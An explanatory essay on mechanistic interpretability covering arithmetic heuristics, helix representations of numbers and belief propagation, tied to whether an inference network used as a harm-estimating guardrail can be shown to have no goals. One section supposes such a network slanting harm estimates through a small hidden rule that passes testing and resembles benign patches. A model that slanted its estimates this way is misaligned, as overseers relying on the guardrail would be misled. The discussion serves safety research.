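# Neural networks that approximate textbook algorithms with many heuristics, and what this means for showing that a network has no goals

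## What it means for a network to run an algorithm

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the steps that lead from input to output, so even the people who trained a network usually cannot say how it arrives at its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that humans can understand.

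That definition assumes a network contains a complete algorithm, but often it contains only part of one. Researchers who analysed networks that do arithmetic, play board games or search graphs have found large collections of narrow rules, sometimes alongside a recognisable textbook algorithm. This matters much less to engineers who only want correct answers than to AI safety researchers who hope to build capable networks without goals of their own, and to confirm the absence of goals by examining the networks' internals.

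### Three ways to add two numbers

To add 47 and 38, the schoolbook method adds the last digits, 7 and 8, to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. Then it adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. This method is an algorithm, a short, general procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a stated kind. Its few lines of instructions work for all pairs of whole numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever added.

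A lookup table can give the sum of any two two-digit numbers without following an addition procedure. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so the table needs 8,100 entries, one for each ordered pair. It cannot give the sum of 147 and 38, because it has no entry for that pair.

A heuristic is a narrow rule that responds to one pattern in the input and favours some answers, but isn't reliable alone. Suppose a network is given 47 + 38. One rule might add two points to every answer ending in 5 when one number ends in 7 and the other in 8. Another might add a point to every answer from 60 to 100 when both numbers are between 30 and 50. A third might add a point to every answer from 80 to 90 when a number in the upper forties is followed by one in the upper thirties. The answer 85 gets four points, 75 gets three and 84 gets two, so 85 has the highest score, although no single rule computes the sum.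 Many such rules added together make a bag of heuristics. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models answer short arithmetic prompts in roughly this way.

On familiar inputs the three methods can be impossible to tell apart, but they make different mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 75, and will be ten too low on every such sum. Without the third rule above, 85 ties with 65, 75 and 95, so the bag of heuristics still gets the last digit right but may be too high or too low. Column addition is also easier to predict, because there is a proof that it works. Anyone who knows that a machine uses it knows what the machine will do with numbers it has never been given. A bag of heuristics usually has no such proof, so predicting its answer requires knowing the rules, their strengths, and how the points add up on that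 input.

### Inside a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, and so are many of the smaller networks that researchers train in order to dissect them. Most of this research uses the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, in arithmetic, numbers and signs. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector starts a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

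The network alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. In "47 + 38 =", a head might copy information about the 47 to the position of the equals sign, where the network has to produce the answer. An MLP layer contains neurons, often thousands of them, and works on each position separately. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the running sum, then adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. If neuron $n$ has activation $a_n$ and vector $v_n$, the whole layer adds $\sum_n a_n v_n$. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the sum at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to total one gives the network's probabilities.

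Because the components' outputs are added together in this design, a bag of heuristics is very easy to build. A neuron that activates for sums in the eighties can slightly raise the logits of 80 to 89, and other neurons can do the rest. The simplest networks can do little else. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs amounts to a set of rules about which token tends to follow which, plus rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". In transformers with two attention layers, they found heads that carry out something closer to a general procedure. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever token came after it.

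### How researchers test an explanation

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that carries out one task. The simplest way to test whether a component belongs to a circuit is to switch it off, or replace its activity with an average, and check whether the network gets worse at the task. This is called ablation.

Activation patching is more precise. A researcher runs the network on 47 + 38 and on 12 + 51, then reruns it on 47 + 38 with one component's activity copied from the 12 + 51 run. If the answer shifts from 85 towards 63, that component carries information the answer depends on. Researchers can also copy activity from an intact run into a corrupted one to see which components restore the right answer.

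A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as the last digit of the answer, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

Faithfulness measures how much of a network's performance a proposed circuit explains. It is the share of that performance that remains when researchers leave the circuit intact and replace the output of every other component with its average. Nikankin and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.96 for the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta.

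A high score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit can be necessary for a task and still explain little about how the network does that task in particular. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the same components appeared across most examples of a task. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only slightly more than ablating a different task's circuit, by 0.7 percentage points under one search method and 5.4 under another. Circuits of individual neurons were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

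### Belief propagation

The textbook algorithm that matters most for the question of goals comes from probability theory. The task is to find the probability of each of many unknown quantities, given evidence about some of them. Each quantity is directly related to a few others. Adding up the probabilities of every combination of values works for three yes-or-no unknowns, which have eight combinations, but is impractical for a hundred, which have about $10^{30}$.

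Belief propagation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s, replaces the enormous sum with many small ones. It is the standard form of message passing, in which the nodes of a graph repeatedly send each other summaries of their evidence. Each node $i$ stands for one unknown. A factor $e_i(s)$ holds the local evidence that this unknown has the value $s$, and a factor $c_{ij}(s, t)$ says how well the value $s$ at node $i$ fits the value $t$ at its neighbour $j$. In the formulation of Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024), in *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, the message from node $i$ to node $j$ is

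$$m_{i \to j}(t) \propto \sum_{s} c_{ij}(s, t)\, e_i(s) \prod_{k \in N_i,\; k \neq j} m_{k \to i}(s)$$

and the resulting estimate for node $i$, its belief, is

$$b_i(s) \propto e_i(s) \prod_{k \in N_i} m_{k \to i}(s).$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of neighbours of $i$, and $\propto$ means that only the ratios between values matter. The message from $i$ to $j$ is the product of the local evidence at $i$ and the incoming messages, weighted by how well each value $s$ fits the value $t$ and summed over all values of $s$. The product leaves out the message from $j$, because including it would send $j$'s own evidence back to $j$ and count it twice.

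Three towns, A, B and C, lie in that order along a road, and each has either rain or dry weather. Neighbouring towns tend to have the same weather, so the factor between each pair of neighbours is 3 if their weather matches and 1 if it differs. A report from A favours rain by 4 to 1, and one from C favours dry weather by 2 to 1. There is no report from B, which counts as 1 to 1. A and C have only one neighbour each, so their messages come first.

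| Message | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13 | 1 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 |
| C to B | 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 | 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 |
| B to A | 3 × 5 + 1 × 7 = 22 | 1 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 |
| B to C | 3 × 13 + 1 × 7 = 46 | 1 × 13 + 3 × 7 = 34 |

B's belief is the product of its two incoming messages: 13 × 5 = 65 for rain and 7 × 7 = 49 for dry, which makes the probability of rain 65/114, or 0.57. For A, the products are 4 × 22 = 88 and 1 × 26 = 26, so the probability of rain is 0.77. A's report alone would have given 0.80, but the distant report of dry weather at C lowers it slightly. For C, the products are 1 × 46 = 46 and 2 × 34 = 68, which gives 0.40. Adding up all eight combinations of weather gives exactly the same three probabilities.

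The method is exact whenever the graph has no loops. Suppose another road joins A directly to C, with the same factor of 3 or 1, and only A has a report. The correct probability of rain at A is still 0.80, since the other towns contribute no evidence. But A's message goes to B, then to C, then back to A, where the algorithm treats it like any other incoming message. A second copy goes round the other way. The ban on echoes doesn't prevent this, because it only stops a town from sending a message straight back to the town it came from. When the messages settle, the belief at A is about 0.85, because the algorithm has counted one report several times.

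In practice the damage varies widely. In *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013) ran the algorithm on several graphs with many loops. On ALARM, a network for monitoring patients in intensive care, it always settled, after about 15 rounds on average, and its estimates were close to the exact probabilities. On QMR-DT, a diagnostic network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, it did not settle in any of the four cases they tried. The estimate for nearly every disease alternated between two quite different values.

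### The claim that a network has no goals

Some proposals for safe AI rely on a network that only estimates probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a prominent one, Scientist AI, as an alternative to AI agents. Bengio and colleagues worry that an agent has reason to preserve itself and gain power, since both help with almost any goal. Scientist AI would combine a model that generates theories about the world with an inference network, a neural network that outputs probabilities of unknown quantities given evidence. The network estimates these probabilities because calculating them exactly is infeasible. Even finding the probability of rain given wet grass requires summing over every other way the grass could have got wet.

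One intended use of the inference network is as a guardrail. An AI agent proposes an action, the network estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This works only if the network doesn't favour any outcome. If it did, it could understate the harm of actions that lead to that outcome, and people would trust the misleading estimates.

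The non-agency claim is that a trained network does not choose its outputs to bring about outcomes, though it may still predict them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) aim for a predictor that can forecast what agents will do, and even what its own answers will cause, without selecting any answer for its effects. They argue that the way they would train such a predictor makes hidden goals unlikely, but they grant that an optimiser in the weights remains a concern.

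Testing the network's answers cannot fully remove that concern, because a network that slanted its estimates only on some rare class of untested questions would still pass. Looking inside the network could help, especially if it runs a known algorithm. Every term on the right-hand side of the message equation is either local evidence, a relation between two unknowns, or a message built from these, so no term represents what happens after somebody reads the answer. If a network computed only this, and if its factors were not themselves slanted, its outputs would depend on the evidence alone. That would support the non-agency claim even for inputs nobody has tested. It is plausible that a network could do this, since *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) found that small transformers trained on tree-shaped data produced probabilities closely matching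 those of exact belief propagation.

The argument from the equation depends mostly on the words "and nothing else". Suppose researchers find message passing at the core of a network, plus a few hundred patches, which are parts of the computation that depart from the core algorithm, and they understand only some of these patches. The argument then covers only the core. The patches are not suspicious in themselves, since a departure from the algorithm can make the network more accurate. On the triangle of towns, belief propagation gives 0.85 where the truth is 0.80, so training for accuracy favours a network that departs from the algorithm there. But a rule that lowered the estimated harm of certain actions by five points would also look like a small departure from message passing, and researchers could not distinguish it from the correction for the loop by size alone.

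## Arithmetic in language models: neurons that each favour some answers

Arithmetic is convenient for studying small rules inside a large network because each problem has a clear right answer and there are textbook methods to compare the network with. Nikankin and colleagues examined four language models that had not been fine-tuned for arithmetic: Llama3-8B, the larger Llama3-70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their running example was the prompt "226 − 68 =", which the models process as four tokens, one for each number and sign. The answer, 158, is a single token, so a model has to produce all three digits at once, without writing down intermediate steps.

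The models differ greatly in how well they do this. With operands from 0 to 300, these were their percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

Division here keeps only the whole-number part of the result, so half of the division prompts have the answer 0, which makes the two older models look better at division than they are. To find each model's circuits, the researchers used only prompts that the model had answered correctly. Their explanation is therefore mostly about how models reach correct answers, and Pythia did so on 4 in 100 subtraction prompts.

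### From the whole network to 3,200 neurons

The search began with activation patching. The researchers ran a model on 226 − 68, copied in the activity of one MLP layer or attention head from an unrelated prompt such as 21 + 17, whose answer is 38, and scored the effect as

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38) - P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158) - P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

where $P$ is a probability before the change and $P^*$ the same probability after it. Suppose the patch raises 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and cuts 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two terms are then 2 and 1, and the score is 1.5. A component that the answer doesn't depend on scores about 0.

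In Llama3-8B, the components with high scores form a short path from the numbers to the equals sign. The first MLP layer adds numerical features to each number separately. One of its neurons activates for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers ending in 8. A few attention heads then copy this information to the equals sign, one for the first number, one for the operator and one for the second number. From about the sixteenth of the model's 32 layers, a probe could read the correct answer at the equals sign, so the MLP layers in the second half of the network must be writing it there.

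The faithfulness of 0.96 is an average over the four operations. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six attention heads and scored between 0.96 and 0.98, while multiplication needed 20 and scored 0.90. These scores compare the correct answer's logit with the highest logit, so a circuit can score above 0.9 and still give a wrong answer the highest logit.

This circuit still contained every MLP layer, each with about 14,000 neurons. Nikankin and colleagues therefore patched neurons one at a time and ranked them by their effect. For each operation, the top 200 neurons in each of the later layers (roughly 1.5% of the layer, and 3,200 neurons in total) were enough for high faithfulness. On average, 54% of the neurons in either of two operations' sets were in both.

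### What a neuron responds to and what it promotes

To describe a neuron, researchers have to find which prompts activate it and which answers its vector promotes. To find the prompts, Nikankin and colleagues plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of operands on a grid. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B appears as a diagonal band because it activates for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. To find the answers, they multiplied the neuron's vector by the network's final matrix, as if that vector were the whole residual stream. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a score for every number the model could answer.

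Sometimes the answers a neuron promotes match the inputs that activate it. One neuron in the last layer activates for sums between 240 and 270, and it most strongly promotes the answers 254, 255, 253 and 256. The researchers call this a direct heuristic. Another neuron activates when an operand is below 100, but it most strongly promotes 922, 169 and 322, which make no sense as sums of small numbers. The researchers call this an indirect heuristic, and think that such neurons mostly pass information on to later layers.

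After looking at many grids, they drew up five types of heuristic:

- A range heuristic responds when an operand or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
- A remainder heuristic responds to numbers that leave a particular remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- A digit-pattern heuristic responds to particular digits in particular places, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- An identical-operands heuristic responds when both numbers are the same. In subtraction it promotes 0.
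- A several-results heuristic, which they defined only for division, promotes a small set of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

A program then compared each neuron with each possible rule. If a rule covered 1,000 operand pairs, for example, the program took the 1,000 pairs to which the neuron responded most strongly. For direct heuristics, it also considered how much the neuron promoted the right answer. If at least 60% of those pairs obeyed the rule, the neuron got the label, and a neuron could get several labels. The program labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation.

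A neuron can receive a label even if up to 40% of its strongest responses fall outside the rule, so the label is not a full description. One subtraction neuron is labelled "result divisible by 8", but the ten answers it promotes most are all divisible by 16, a divisor that was not on the list. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined the types and may have imposed their own categories on the network. The 91% figure also depends on how many patterns the list allows. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on 320 important addition neurons in Llama3-8B and could label only 66. This doesn't refute the 91% figure, because they looked only for rules about a single digit of the result, but it does make "91% explained" a poor reading of that figure.

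### A subtraction as a sum of votes

Each neuron's contribution to an answer's logit works like a vote. In the table below, the range rule is modelled on the neuron in layer 24, and the other rules are of kinds the researchers found. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Rule | 158 | 168 | 153 | 157 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
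| Result ends in 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Result leaves 3 after division by 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Each rule also allows other answers, but 158 is the only candidate that satisfies all four. If these candidates were the only possible answers, 158 would get 48% of the probability. With twice as many neurons following the same rules, every total would double and 158's share would rise to 76%. Many weak rules can therefore combine to give one answer a high probability.

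The table also shows that without the range rule, 158 ties with 258. Without the last-digit rule it ties with 153, and without the tens-digit rule it ties with 168. Removing the remainder rule doesn't change the answer, because 158 still leads by a full point.

### Switching the rules off

Real networks behave in a similar way. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons labelled with a given rule, then tested the model on 100 prompts that fitted the rule and 100 that did not, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the prompts that fitted the rule, and by less on the others. They give two reasons why it did not fall further. Some neurons do not activate on all the prompts their rule covers, and several other rules also support the answer to each prompt.

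In a second experiment, the researchers took a single prompt, worked out which rules applied to its operands and correct answer, and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. This impaired performance much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose labels did not apply. The labels can therefore be used to predict, at least roughly, which neurons a particular sum depends on.

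The heuristics are much worse at predicting mistakes. In a comparison of 50 prompts the model answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly, the second group had more matching neurons on average, the opposite of what one would expect if the model failed because too few rules applied. Together, though, the heuristic neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less on the prompts the model got wrong.

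The researchers also checked whether Pythia had developed a different mechanism earlier in training. They analysed saved copies of the model from step 23,000 to step 143,000 and found that the final set of heuristic neurons had built up gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that would remain in the final set already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of a separate mechanism that could take over. But Pythia is poor at arithmetic, and a model that answers 97% of additions correctly may have developed differently.

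### Symbols, words and code

All of these prompts were bare equations. A model might use different mechanisms for a word problem such as "Anna has 226 apples and gives away 68", and its accuracy depends on how the problem is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B solved 75% of multiplications written as equations, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems.

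They ranked the neurons separately for each format in three Llama-3 models and kept those that were important in all three formats. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. When they averaged out every other neuron in the later layers and left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, the shared neurons were enough for nearly full performance on addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons hurt performance far more than removing the same number of random ones.

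To repair failures, Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model had solved in one format but got wrong as an equation, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share one circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state. The evidence that the formats share neurons is good. The repair is weaker evidence about how those neurons calculate, because the copied activity came from a run that had already reached the right answer for the same two numbers, and copying would work with any neurons that carry the answer, however it was calculated.

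The neurons also reappeared across formats more reliably than they kept the same labels. Only 30.6% of the labelled shared neurons had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats. The share ranged from 20% for multiplication to 54% for addition. That is far above chance, and exact agreement is a strict test when a neuron can have several labels. Still, labels based on equations alone would often have been partly wrong about the neurons' role in word problems.

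### Editing the answer

Steering a network to a chosen wrong answer is harder than breaking its arithmetic, so it is a stricter test of whether researchers understand the neurons. Du and colleagues tried to steer Llama3-8B in this way, for example to answer 137 for 120 + 16. They first trained a linear classifier to read each digit of the result from the 320 neurons, and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To turn a final 6 into a 7, they set the top 50 neurons for "ends in 6" to zero, and the top 50 for "ends in 7" to their average activity on problems whose answer ends in 7.

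The method changed the last digit as intended in 81.4% of attempts and the tens digit in 68.1%. It changed the hundreds digit in only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons of each kind. Success also varied with the digits involved. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 30% of the time. The method was less reliable in other models, averaging 49% for the last digit in Llama3.2-3B and 42% in Llama3-70B. When the correct digit was the target, the method also fixed 213 of 388 errors in the last digit.

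Editing about a hundred neurons, out of hundreds of thousands, was usually enough to move an answer to a chosen value. This is slightly worrying for an inference network, because a rule that slanted certain probability estimates could be just as small. However, researchers made these edits from outside, and nothing suggests that training would produce anything similar by itself.

### Heuristics or parts of a procedure

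Switching neurons off shows that the answer depends on them, but this would also be true if they were parts of an orderly method. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that the neurons are, to some extent, parts of such a method. In Llama 3 and OLMo 2, they found groups of neurons that respond to the units, tens or hundreds digit, even though these models read a three-digit number as one token.

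The researchers' main test was to swap one digit. While the model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units group with that group's activity from a run on 261 + 512 = 773. If the group handles only the units, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, the swap changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups contained on average about 60% of the neurons in each MLP layer studied, so this intervention is much coarser than editing 50 neurons.

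For three-digit sums, "between 900 and 999" and "the hundreds digit is 9" are the same condition, so a neuron that activates for these sums can be described as a range heuristic or as a digit detector. Baeumel and colleagues found such a neuron in the hundreds group, and a neuron that detects even results in the units group. Their sample was small and they judged the patterns by eye. If they are right, some of the "bag" of heuristics is a set of parts from a digit-by-digit method, and the choice between calling the process heuristics or an algorithm is partly a choice of description. Other researchers describe the same additions in terms of numbers arranged on a helix, which also looks more like a single procedure.

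Column addition is reliable because it carries, so neurons that handle each digit separately are not enough to implement it. Baeumel and colleagues again patched the units group while the model computed 347 + 231 = 578, this time with values from 347 + 415 = 762. The new units digit is 2, and because 7 + 5 = 12, the tens digit should also rise by one, giving 582. The model's answer moved mainly towards 572, which omits the carry, so this model seems to compute carries outside the units group.

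### Looking one digit ahead

Language models write numbers from left to right, the opposite of the order in which people add them. A model that writes one digit at a time must therefore produce the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402 before the digits that follow it, even though the 4 depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models use a shortcut, predicting the carry from the next column alone.

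Let $t$ be the sum of the two tens digits. If $t$ is 8 or less, nothing carries into the hundreds, and if $t$ is 10 or more, a 1 always does. If $t = 9$, a 1 carries only when the units digits sum to 10 or more. For 147 + 293, $t = 4 + 9 = 13$, so the shortcut of checking only the tens digits correctly carries 1. For 147 + 255, $t = 4 + 5 = 9$, so a model that uses only this shortcut can only guess between 302 and 402.

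The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token. Both got the first digit right in at least 98% of cases when the tens digits did not add to 9. When they did, accuracy was 71 to 77% for Mistral and 81 to 86% for Gemma. Similarly, while the models were producing the first digit, probes of their activity identified the tens digit of the answer more accurately than the units digit, which they got right less than 24% of the time.

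The shortcut correctly predicts where the errors fall, but not exactly how many there are. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that it should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, which is close to the 94.6 to 98.0% they measured. However, their calculation treats the 19 possible values of $t$ as equally likely. With random digits, $t = 9$ comes up one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to 95%. The models are also right in 71 to 86% of those cases, whereas guessing would make them right in half, so they must have some information about the units.

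Adding more numbers makes the shortcut less accurate, because the carry can be larger. With four numbers, the carry can reach 3, and 9 of the 37 possible sums of the tens digits are ambiguous. Accuracy on the first digit fell as the researchers added more numbers, and in prompts that included one solved example, it fell roughly as the shortcut predicts.

Llama-3 avoids the problem on three-digit sums because it writes the whole answer as one token, and it got nearly all of them right. The problem returned with six-digit numbers, which Llama-3 splits into two tokens. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for sums such as 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds into the thousands. This is relevant to the other limit Nikankin and colleagues state, which is that they studied only models that read several digits as one token. They warn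 that models that read single digits might work differently.

Errors from a shortcut of this sort are far easier to predict than errors from a large bag of rules. The shortcut is the ordinary algorithm cut short after one column, so anyone who knows about it can list the sums at risk without testing them. Finding the carry itself inside a network has been harder. If a model stores "carry 1" somewhere, replacing it with "carry 0" should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that Llama3.1-8B gets over 99% of such two-digit additions right, yet the standard method, which searches for a suitable direction or set of directions in the activity, fails to find a carry that behaves this way. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes two further attempts to control the carry by changing a model's internal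 activity. Neither supported a simple account, though the paper warns that such failures do not show that the information is absent.

### Multiplying longer numbers

With multiplication the carries become the main difficulty. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0. For each position $k$, the schoolbook method forms a running sum

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1},$$

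writes down its last digit, and carries the rest as $r_k$. For 12 × 34, the units give 2 × 4 = 8. The tens give 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the method writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds give 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right already depends on ten of the sixteen digit products.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on such products from scratch. With ordinary training, a two-layer network got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and a 12-layer network did no better. The two-layer network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then one more, but never learned the four in the middle.

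The same small network reached 100% accuracy when the researchers changed the training. They first included the written working in each example, then gradually removed it until only the question and answer remained. By the end, the network did the intermediate steps internally. Heads in its first layer attended to pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier tokens, and heads in its second layer collected the products needed for each answer digit. A linear probe could also read $\hat{c}_k$ much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed. The learned procedure is much closer to the schoolbook method than to a bag of heuristics, although ordinary training had produced only partial rules in the same architecture.

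Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, meaning that the middle digits need information from many distant tokens at once. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this. Each step of long multiplication on paper involves only two digits and a carry, so on this view the distance comes from writing the problem as a line of text, and a better layout would remove it. The layout may well make the task harder, but it cannot be the whole obstacle, because Bai and colleagues also reached 99% without changing it, by training the network to predict $\hat{c}_k$ along with each digit.

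## When a set of local rules amounts to an algorithm

A few dozen neurons may together carry out a procedure that works for every pair of numbers, even if each one looks like a narrow rule when researchers study it alone. One such neuron might raise the score of every answer ending in 5. Baeumel and colleagues suggested this for digit-by-digit addition, and other researchers have suggested it for a stranger procedure in which the network represents numbers as positions on circles.

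### Addition as rotation

The idea comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which is addition on a loop. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 12. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add on a loop of 113 numbers. Its training examples included sums such as 55 + 71 = 13, but no rule for adding. At first the network only memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

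By then the network was turning each number $a$ into an angle, $2\pi k a / 113$, where the whole number $k$ sets how far round the circle each step goes. It stored the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers means rotating by one angle and then by the other, and the formulas for adding angles give the final position:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha + \beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

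A few multiplications and additions are therefore enough. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn ends where it began. Each possible answer $c$ then gets the score $\cos(2\pi k(a + b - c)/113)$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

One circle is not enough in practice. For 55 + 71 with $k = 1$, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and 14 scores 0.998, so a little noise could put 14 ahead. With $k = 40$, 14 scores only −0.61, but 61 scores 0.998. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for 13, 0.39 for 14 and 0.11 for 61. However, 16 still gets 1.91, so more circles are useful. The trained network combined five.

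### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the same method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right in their tests, compared with 23% in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, probably because Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers from 0 to 99 and added instructions to the prompt.

They proposed that the vector for a number $a$ is roughly a fixed matrix multiplied by nine quantities: $a$ itself, and $\cos(2\pi a/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi a/T)$ for the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix because a circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a spring. In an example from *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of related research, 17 is at position 1 on the circle of period 2, position 2 on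 that of period 5, position 7 on that of period 10 and position 17 on that of period 100. The smaller circles help distinguish nearby numbers. For example, 16, 17 and 18 are very close together on the largest circle, but the circle of period 2 separates 17 from both neighbours.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's vector. The complete vector for the right number raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. The helix approximation alone raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix did less well on other tasks. When the model multiplied by 1.5, the helix raised the logit by 5.16, compared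 with 6.65 for the general-purpose summary and 7.86 for the complete vector, so the vectors contain useful structure that the helix does not capture.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the equals sign. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the neurons (4,587) were enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the rest were set to their averages. Kantamneni and Tegmark wrote a formula for the input to each of these neurons, using waves with the four periods. Replacing the real inputs with the formula's values kept about 75% of the performance.

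This account is incomplete because the researchers could not isolate the computation that does the addition. They suspect that layers 14 to 18 use the formulas for adding angles, but they accept that rotation may be only one of several methods the models combine. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of the main model that Nikankin and colleagues studied.

### The same parts under two descriptions

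The sum 36 + 59 shows how close the two accounts are. Each circle needs only the remainders of the two numbers:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | How a neuron for this sum would look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Result is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Result is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Result ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | roughly 95 | Result is between about 80 and 110 |

The first three rows leave 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195 as candidates. If the large circle is precise enough to place the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 remains.

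Every entry in the last column would count as a heuristic on Nikankin and colleagues' list. A wave of period 10 that peaks at 5 also peaks at 15 and 25, so a researcher who looks at the neuron's strongest responses sees "ends in 5". A wave of period 100 that peaks at 95 stays above half its height from 79 to 111, so it looks like a range rule. Unlike a rule about a single range, though, the wave rises again near 195.

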